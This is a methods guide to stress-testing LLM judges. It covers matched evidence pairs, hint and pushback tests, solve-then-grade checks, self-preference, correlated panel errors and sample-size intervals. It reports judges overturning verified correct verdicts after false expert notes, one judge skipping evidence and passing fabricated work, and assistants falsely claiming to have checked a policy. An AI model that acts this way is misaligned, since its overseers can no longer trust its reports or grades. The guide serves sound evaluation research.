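A team can test a judge's skepticism with matched pairs, two copies of the work that make the same confident statement and differ only in the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) lists useful distinctions for building these pairs, such as planned versus executed, attempted versus succeeded, read versus modified, and claimed versus actual verification. GroundEval adds the case of missing searches.

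| Statement in both copies | Supported copy | Unsupported copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Your return is booked." | The booking appears in the log. | The assistant only planned to book it. |
| "I've issued your refund." | The refund call succeeds. | The refund call returns an error. |
| "I've updated your address." | The assistant changes the address. | The assistant only opens the customer's record. |
| "I have checked the current policy." | The assistant opens the policy. | The assistant never opens it. |
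| "You have no other open orders." | The assistant searches both order systems. | The assistant searches one of them. |

The rubric must require claims about the assistant's own actions to be true. Otherwise a judge could rightly pass a reply in which the assistant gives the correct 30-day limit but falsely claims to have looked it up. The pairs should cover both missing and contradictory evidence, because judges often find omissions harder to notice. Whoever edits the log should then check that no later message reveals the answer, for example by quoting a refund number.

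The shop should also make a version of each copy with a neutral closing message, such as "Is there anything else I can help with?" This shows how much the confident statement itself affects the verdict. Suppose the criterion is "the refund has been issued" and the judge gives these results:

| Closing message | Passed, refund in the log | Passed, no refund in the log | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
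| Confident | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Neutral | 88% | 41% | 1.40 | −0.47 |

The confident message lowers the catch rate from 59% to 40%, but the judge distinguishes real refunds from missing ones equally well in both rows. The shop could remove the closing message before judging or raise the pass mark. If d′ were close to zero in both rows, neither change would help much, and the shop would need better evidence for the judge or a different model.

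The supported copies measure false alarms, but they may be too easy for the judge. The shop should also test it on ordinary sound work, including replies that describe careful checking at length and replies whose evidence takes some effort to find in the log. An overly suspicious judge is most likely to fail good work in those cases.

As with planted defects, a correct "fail" should count only if the judge gives the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores its judges this way.

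If the test shows that the judge accepts unsupported claims, the shop could try a prompt that names acceptable evidence. The judge prompt in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) says to prefer concrete evidence, such as a tool call, over the agent's own claims, and to answer "no" when uncertain. The preference for evidence could improve discriminability, while the rule about uncertainty mainly makes the judge stricter. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also tells its judge to disregard claims from outside the work, such as an expert's approval. The judge's response to those claims needs a separate test. The shop should add such instructions one at a time and recalculate d′ and c after each.

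## Holding a verdict against hints and pushback

A judge's prompt often contains opinions about the work as well as the work itself. A reviewer's note, a label from a cheaper first check or the name of the reply's author can suggest a verdict. In some systems, people or other models can dispute the verdict afterwards. Explanations inside the graded work can also sway a judge, but these hints and disputes come from outside the work, so a team can often remove them if they do harm.

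### The cue test

A cue is a statement in the prompt that hints at a verdict without giving evidence for it. The team has the judge grade each item three times without the cue and takes the majority verdict. The team then repeats this with the cue added and nothing else changed. A second set of runs without the cue shows how many verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same.

Each cue should appear with both good and faulty work, so that the same words are true in one case and false in the other.

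| Note in the prompt | Reply stating 30 days | Reply promising 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| "A returns expert checked this reply and it is correct." | True | False |
| "A returns expert checked this reply and it is wrong." | False | True |
| "The assistant sent this reply on a Tuesday." | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The right verdict on each reply is the same whatever the note says. The team counts changes in both directions:

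- Harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that the cue made wrong / all verdicts that were correct without it.
- Helpful flip rate = wrong verdicts that the cue made correct / all verdicts that were wrong without it.

The test should also count changes from "fail" to "pass" separately from changes the other way. Even correct cues can make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the shop's labelled replies include a reviewer's correct note, the judge can match the labels by copying the note.

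### A judge that confirmed the work and then failed it

In November 2026, *Grounded but Not Immune* reported this test on judges that can query databases, open files and run code. In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a cue, the judge counted the rows, checked individual records and passed the work with 99% confidence. When told in a note that an expert had verified the agent's failure, the judge again found all 200 records and acknowledged that the evidence pointed strongly to success. It still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

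The full experiment covered four judges and about 980 items from five benchmarks of coding, terminal, file, database and web-search tasks. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. The two flip rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
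| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

A team choosing by accuracy alone would have picked Opus, which ranked last once the notes were added. Sonnet's result may look better than it should, because Sonnet had done the work being judged in two of the five benchmarks. On the other three, its harmful flip rate was 21%, still about half of Opus's 40%.

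A remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert. In a separate experiment, Sonnet listed the faults in failed work, and a note asserting that certain faults were present added two to three times as many faults to its list as a note asking it to check for them. The shop's first-pass screen should therefore write "check whether the refund went through" rather than "the refund did not go through".

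On four of the five benchmarks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, where the rates were 21% for false reports of failure and 36% for false reports of success. So a team can't assume that false reports will only make its judge stricter.

### Why access to evidence did not help

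The judges usually had the evidence they needed and gave it less weight than the note. Three people independently classified 97 of the overturned verdicts. By majority, they found that in 73% of them, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it. In 18% it had investigated less thoroughly than before, and in 9% it had invented evidence or a requirement.

In one case, the judge investigated less thoroughly after a cue. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own 12-row tables instead. Without a cue, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After a note said the work met every requirement, the judge never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

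The two Claude judges changed more correct verdicts when they took more steps. *Grounded but Not Immune* interprets this as a sign that investigating harder offers no protection, but the experiment didn't control the number of steps. A judge may keep checking because its findings contradict the note, as happened with the migration, so the conflict could be causing the extra steps.

Some deference is reasonable, since the judge couldn't detect that the note was false and a real expert might have seen a fault that its checks missed. But the note described no fault, and the judge had checked the stated requirements. Passing the work and reporting the disagreement would have been more useful.

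A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful flip rate from 18% to 5%, but also cut its helpful flip rate from 30% to 12%. Sonnet starts with about three correct verdicts for every wrong one, so per 100 items the instruction would save about ten correct verdicts and lose four or five corrections. Across the four judges, only a third of corrections came from better investigation. The instruction seems worth using, despite the study's emphasis on the larger drop in helpful flips. Leaving other reviewers' verdicts out of the prompt is even simpler.

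### Labels that the stated reasons leave out

In the migration example, the judge's output stated that it was deferring, but a judge's reasons may give no sign of what influenced it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (*The Silent Judge*, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts with labels stating who wrote each one or when. They used 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, and ran each pair again with the labels swapped.

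| Judge and texts | Labels | First text chosen | First text chosen, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | First from 2025, second from 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, explanations | First by an expert, second of unknown origin | 62% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | First by a human, second by a language model | 83% | 61% |

None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Someone reviewing these explanations could not have spotted the labels' effect. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, and a longer one might have revealed more.

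Both models are old, and some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The figures are also net changes, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Marioriyad and colleagues report no results without labels, so it is unclear whether the "2025" label helped a text or the "1950" label hurt it.

A team running this test has to choose labels that are irrelevant to its criterion. For example, the date of a reply is relevant if the shop changed its returns policy in March, because the date then affects whether the reply was correct.

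In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary so that their content would not differ. Five small open models compared the paraphrases, first with swapped labels and then with the correct ones. The verdict changed on 76% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model. It changed on 5% to 22% when the judge first had to write notes with quotations and then score from those notes alone.

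Fixing the evidence first seems to help, although the study gives no confidence intervals. The judges with fixed notes called most unlabelled pairs equal, but frequent ties don't seem to explain the improvement. Judges that assessed each criterion without fixing their notes also called most of these pairs equal, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the labels changed. The shop could have its judge quote the relevant policy before showing it any label that the shop can't leave out.

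### Pushback after the verdict

Most judges return a verdict and never receive a reply, so a pushback test matters when someone can appeal the verdict, or when the graded assistant can see it and argue with it. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) is the broadest such test. It tests nine judges on six datasets, which cover the safety of replies (WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF), toxicity (ToxiGen), whether a text is AI-written (MAGE), and hedging and refusal in political answers (Paired Prompts). The judges gave both two-way verdicts and scores from 1 to 5, for 14 tasks in total.

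Repeating the prompt, adding a random string or reordering two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed, 1 turn | Two-way verdicts changed, 10 turns | Scores changed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 12.3% |
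| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers who all disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| A mixture of these | 21.7% | 37.1% | 23.7% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 25% to 71% for scripted challenges and 62% to 91% for the adaptive model. These figures match the averages for different tasks, although the paper describes them as rates for every judge. The first range appears to cover only two-way verdicts challenged by the three invented reviewers. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded.

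The items were also deliberately difficult. The scripted challenges changed 18% to 29% of two-way verdicts on them, compared with 12% to 20% on a random sample from WildGuard. The adaptive model changed about 70% on both sets.

Repeatability did not reliably predict how well a judge withstood pushback. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts after the trivial edits but kept 51% under pressure, averaged over the six challenges. Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 9% after the edits and kept 81% under pressure. However, the three judges that held their verdicts best were the only three with reasoning switched on, so the ranking may partly reflect that setting.

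On the datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure and 70% of those under adaptive pressure were for the worse. *Jagged Judges* concludes that pressure usually does harm. That is right about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the judges yielded regardless of whether their first verdict was correct. Every challenge opposed the first verdict, so a judge that is right 75% of the time at first and yields at random would make 75% of its changes for the worse.

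Suppose such a judge changes 20 of 100 verdicts, 12 from correct to wrong and 8 from wrong to correct. Its accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. But it has abandoned 16% of its correct verdicts and 32% of its wrong ones, so it can partly distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. A team should report these two rates separately.

### Telling a sound judge from a stubborn one

A judge that never changes its verdict would score perfectly on every test for false cues and baseless pushback. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests models on questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted far more corrections.

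Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two behaviours separately:

- Unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned under bare pressure / all answers that were correct at first.
- Rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first.

One study tested four small open models on factual questions and maths. Under pressure, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and updated 60.7% of its wrong ones, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1% and updated 53.7%. Training a model to resist pressure could also make it ignore evidence. On one fact-checking set, such training cut the rate at which Llama gave up correct answers by 33 points, but cut the rate at which it updated wrong ones by 49 to 54 points. A team that makes its judge firmer should therefore retest whether it accepts good arguments.

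A model that believed anything it read would score 100% on the updating rate, because the evidence always supports the correct answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) used arguments for both correct and incorrect answers. They selected questions so that each of eight models was right about half the time, then challenged each model with another model's answer, which was correct whenever the first answer was wrong.

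| How the other answer was presented | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model's own answer, in a new request | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
| As a reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| As a reply stating only "The answer should be" and the answer | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

The bare assertion changed the most answers, but the comparison in a new request improved accuracy the most. The shop could handle appeals the same way, with a new request that contains the reply, the policy and the objection as a claim to check. These models still abandoned nearly a third of their correct answers in that format, so the procedure needs testing too.

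The team can use matched pairs again to build a control for justified revision, with the same objection in both copies but different evidence attached. Suppose the shop gives members 60 days to return boots and allows no returns on final-sale items. The first prompt leaves out the customer and order records, and the relevant record comes with the objection.

| First verdict | Objection | Attached record | Right response |
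|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, for promising 60 days | "This customer is a member." | Member | Change to pass |
| Fail, for promising 60 days | "This customer is a member." | Not a member | Keep the fail |
| Pass, for stating 30 days | "These boots were a final sale." | Final sale | Change to fail |
| Pass, for stating 30 days | "These boots were a final sale." | Ordinary sale | Keep the pass |

Testing both directions exposes a judge that simply becomes stricter or more lenient after any objection. The result is

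discrimination = share of justified revisions made − share of unjustified revisions made.

This score works like Youden's J, so a judge that never changes its verdict, or always does, gets 0. The team should also report both shares. Adding "Are you sure?" and a neutral request to repeat the verdict would show how much of the change in verdicts comes from pressure alone.

These pairs test how the judge handles new evidence, but in a real appeal the evidence may already have been in the original prompt. The shop should also collect the judge's mistakes on its labelled set and write objections that point to the passage the judge overlooked. For each one, it needs a matching objection that disputes a correct verdict by citing a real passage but misreading it.

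## Competence at the task and independence from the graded model

A judge that can't work out the right answer has little to rely on when a note or an objection contradicts it. Suppose a customer asks for the last day to return boots delivered on 30 January 2026. The 30-day return window ends on 1 March, and a judge that works out a different date will fail the correct reply. If the judge runs on the same model as the assistant, it may make the same mistake as the assistant and pass a wrong date.

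### Grading questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked each of 1,200 answers from six models three times. Five of those models also judged the answers, so the team could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had missed. The table shows the judges' kappa with the experts when marking single answers right or wrong.

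| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Missed, no reference | Missed, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had missed. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which may explain some of the gap between solved and missed questions. But the last two columns cover the same answers, so the mix can't explain why expert references helped so much.

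A judge's own answer makes a poor reference when that answer is wrong. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong. Writing a solution first helped GPT-4 in the original MT-Bench study, but a team can't count on this to help with questions beyond the judge's ability.

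A model can write the reference answers, but a person has to check them. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed. With a subtly wrong reference, it fell to 0.21.

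### When a reference doesn't help

*AgentJudgeBench* seems to show the opposite. Six judges scored the tool calls that five models had planned for 3,808 synthetic tasks, both with and without seeing the correct sequence of calls. A program scored the same plans, and alignment measures, on a 100-point scale, how close a judge's scores were to the program's. On average, showing the correct sequence lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

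Much of the conflict disappears when the results are split by difficulty. The table averages the published figures over the five models.

| Judge | Effect of the reference, easy requests | Effect of the reference, hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.1 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −5.6 | −0.7 |

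On the hard requests, which were vaguer, the reference helped every judge except Gemini. The results on easy requests also overstate how well the judges did without a reference, because their prompt made full marks the default and most plans for easy requests were right. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment on hard requests rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' plans.

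*AgentJudgeBench* attributes the losses to over-reliance on the reference, because judges penalized plans that would work but put the calls in a different order. As a control, the researchers gave judges a reference from an unrelated task. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was the same with the correct and unrelated references, which the paper takes as confirmation of over-reliance. That seems mistaken, since a judge that relied on an unrelated reference would have rejected nearly every plan. The different prompt may simply have made Gemini stricter. Either way, a team should run its judge with and without references, and tell it when answers that differ from the reference are acceptable.

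### The solve-then-grade test

A team can find out whether its judge has this weakness by having it do the task first:

1. Give the judge each question in a fresh request, with the evidence it will have when grading but without the reply to be graded.
2. Mark its answers against the reference labels, and count a missing or unfinished answer as a failure.
3. Have it grade at least one right and one wrong reply to every question.
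4. Compare its catch rate and false alarm rate on the questions it solved with those on the questions it missed.
5. Repeat the grading with a checked reference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple model of why solving limits grading. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and passes the work if the two match. If the judge is right with probability c and each question has k possible answers, then

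share of correct work passed = c

share of wrong work passed = (1 − c) / (k − 1).

Wrong work passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, and the second formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across the k − 1 wrong answers. Youden's J is the share of correct answers passed minus the share of wrong answers passed. A judge that solves 63% of four-option questions would pass 63% of correct answers and 12% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.51. One that solves 25%, no better than guessing, would have a J of 0. A judge also needs to be independent of the graded model, because more wrong work passes if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

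The experiments broadly fit the model. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of five-option research maths questions and graded them at chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. It solved 57% of factual questions and graded those with an AUROC of 0.74. But solving questions more often than chance isn't enough to grade them well. Three small models solved 26% to 42% of four-option science questions, yet their grading AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.55.

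Two procedural details made a large difference in these experiments. Sonnet's score on the science questions was 84% when the researchers ignored unfinished answers and 63% when they counted them as failures. Its AUROC on the factual questions was 0.86 when they compared answers across all questions, but 0.74 when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question. A judge can get the higher AUROC partly by giving low scores to any answer to a hard question.

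The model doesn't apply when checking is easier than solving. A judge with the returns policy in its prompt can verify the answer "30 days" by reading the policy, even if it couldn't have guessed the period. Conversely, *S2J* (2025) found that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Comparing a judge's results on solving and judging the same problems can therefore suggest what to fix.

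| Solved questions | Missed questions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grades well | Grades poorly | Add a checked reference or the source document, or send such questions to a stronger judge. |
| Grades well | Grades well | Nothing, since the judge can check what it can't solve. |
| Grades poorly | Grades poorly | Look at the rubric and the judge's leniency before adding references. |

For open-ended requests, the team can test the judge's competence by asking it to improve a weak response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge had to identify which of two responses had benefited from a user's feedback. It was right 87.7% of the time on requests where it could improve the response unaided, and 72.2% of the time on those where it couldn't.

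### Why a preference for its own answers isn't proof of bias

Suppose the shop compares its assistant with a rival's, using a judge that runs on the same model as its own assistant. The judge prefers the shop's assistant in 70% of comparisons. If experts prefer it only half the time, the judge is probably biased, but if they also prefer it 70% of the time, the assistant may just be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers to maths and code problems with checkable answers mainly because those answers were better.

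With labels of true quality, the shop can look only at comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose. Even there, a vote for its own answer may be a mistake rather than favoritism. A model grades worst on the questions it got wrong, and all of its own wrong answers are to those questions. This may partly explain why Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

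Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for it by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer.

The judge compares each answer with the same better one. When the team reran four earlier experiments this way, about half the results lost statistical significance. On reading comprehension, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own worse answer 30% of the time, which was 6.5 points less often than it chose other models' bad answers. Some self-preference remained on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, where Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than it chose other models' bad answers.

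The excess on AlpacaEval also grew with size among Qwen 2.5 models, from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion. But the quality labels came from three other models, following the method in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A strong model that disagrees with such labels about its own answer may sometimes be right.

### Twenty models compared on answers of equal quality

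Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, took another approach. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, in both orders, and the researchers calculated

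bias = share of pairs where it picks its own answer in both orders − share of outside pairs where it picks a designated answer in both orders.

The outside pairs contain two other models' answers, also of equal quality. In a separate competence check, each model had to pick the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the designated answer | Bias | Competence check |
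|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 points | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Thirteen models scored at least 80% on the competence check, but only three of them had a bias of 8 points or less in either direction. A high competence score is therefore weak evidence that a judge grades its own answers fairly.

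The cause of the bias is less certain. The formula can't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the outside pairs does so. It counts each outside pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the second term is always half the share of pairs with a consistent winner, whatever style the judge favors. A model that favors bulleted lists and writes them would therefore look biased toward its own answers, even if it favored other models' lists just as much. "Equal quality" is also approximate, since the rank correlation between GPT-5's and Gemini's scores was only 0.66. Claude's negative figure could mean that it underrates its own answers or that the two models overrated them.

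### Comparing judges on the same answers

One way around this problem is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open model families compare answers from the same four families, but no judge saw its own output (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026). In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting half a win when the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

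| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges show about the same favouritism towards their own families when judges are compared on the same answers. The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gives Qwen's judge a bias of 16 points and Yi's none, but only because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

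The effect remained after accounting for two people's agreed verdicts on a sample of the pairs. Familiarity might explain much of it. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, per word fragment, and accounting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%. The judges are old models, and more than half of their choices changed with the order of the answers, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

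Recent judges with good references seem to differ much less. In November 2026, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mark the same puzzle answers, and no model's score differed by more than 1.6 points between judges. With an earlier set of fragmentary references, Opus 4.8 scored its own family 1.4 points higher than the other two judges did. Opus 5.5 is also a Claude model, so the 1.4-point gap may understate the favouritism.

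Hiding the author's name from the judge is worth doing, but it may not be enough to prevent self-preference, because ordinary text carries stylistic clues to its author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task without such clues. Self-preference disappeared when the judges worked blind, but they scored a choice higher when it was labeled as their own, even if the label was false. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but a full paraphrase could reverse this effect.

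### Using one model for both roles

The case for a separate judge is that a model may favour its own replies and miss mistakes it would make itself. Hamel Husain (2025), in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?*, argues that using the same model is usually fine. He recommends judges that make one narrow pass-or-fail decision, which is a different task from writing the reply. He assesses a judge by how often it catches bad work and passes good work, measured against held-out human labels. He would try another model only if those rates are poor, partly because adding a provider can take an organization considerable effort.

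Husain's argument is convincing when the judge checks a single assistant. If the labelled replies come from that assistant, any leniency towards it has already lowered the measured catch rate. The argument is weaker when the shop compares assistants. Suppose two assistants are each right 80% of the time, and the judge has a false alarm rate of 5% for both. If the judge catches 60% of the errors made by the assistant from its own model family and 75% of the other's, the measured pass rates are 84% and 81%, even though the assistants are equally accurate. The shop would need labelled replies from both assistants to measure the judge's error rates separately for each.

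Using the same model as both judge and assistant is also riskier when the verdicts are used to train the assistant, because training can reinforce the mistakes the two share. In that case, a judge from another model family is the safer default if it is equally competent.

### Panels and shared mistakes

A panel of several judges seems like an obvious way to avoid depending on one model, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss a share m of faulty replies, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then

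share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Suppose two judges each miss 30% of bad replies, and a reply fails if either judge fails it. Together they miss 9% when the correlation between their misses, r, is 0, about 17% when r is 0.4, and 30% when r is 1. Letting either judge fail a reply also raises the false-alarm rate, up to the sum of their separate rates.

The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang et al.) found that errors were highly correlated between repeated votes by the same judge. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

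Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges from seven model families classified whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel would be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although choosing that member required knowing the right answers.

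Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Some of these shared errors may reflect debatable labels, since people often disagreed on the items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

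Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check product data, and the panel outperformed every member even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. But in *AgentJudgeBench*, six judges together did no better than the best one.

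The shop can choose a second judge for its own task by listing the faults its main judge misses and testing each candidate on them. The best choice may be a less accurate model that catches more of those faults, as long as its false alarms are tolerable. If every candidate misses the same wrong return dates, a short program that checks them by adding 30 days to the delivery date will help more than another model.

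## Sample sizes, pass marks and false alarms

A judge that catches all 50 planted defects may still miss about 6% of defects in general. A judge with a 6% miss rate has a 4.5% chance of catching 50 in a row (0.94⁵⁰), so a perfect score is barely enough evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 6%. More generally, if a judge misses none of n defects, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three).

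The rule also works for a judge that catches nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of the 23 defects that people had confirmed in one batch, so by the rule its catch rate on such defects could be at most about 13%.

### Intervals for the catch rate

Most judges catch some faults and miss others, and the Wilson interval covers those cases. If the judge catches a share p of n faulty items, the interval is

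[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down on small tests. For 50 catches out of 50 it runs from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval usually contains the true value within 2.5 points of the promised 95% of the time, while the textbook interval falls short, especially with few items and a high p. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, on fewer than 100 items.

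| Faulty items in the test | 95% interval if the judge catches 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 26% |
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 10% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |

Only faulty items provide information about the catch rate. If 5% of its replies are wrong, the shop would have to label about 1,000 random replies to find 50 wrong ones. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early-stage system, with difficult cases deliberately included. If the 100 replies were chosen at random, only about five would be faulty, and a judge that caught all five could still have a miss rate of 45%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that many studies don't explain their choice of sample size.

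The effective sample is smaller still if the defects resemble each other. For example, changing "30 days" to ten different wrong periods mostly tests the same skill ten times. If the 50 defects are ten variations on each of five faults, and the judge's results on variations of the same fault have a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine, independent defects.

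*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval. The shop wants to know the second, because it cares about next month's faults and not these 50. The intervals in the table apply to future faults only if the test faults are a fair sample of them.

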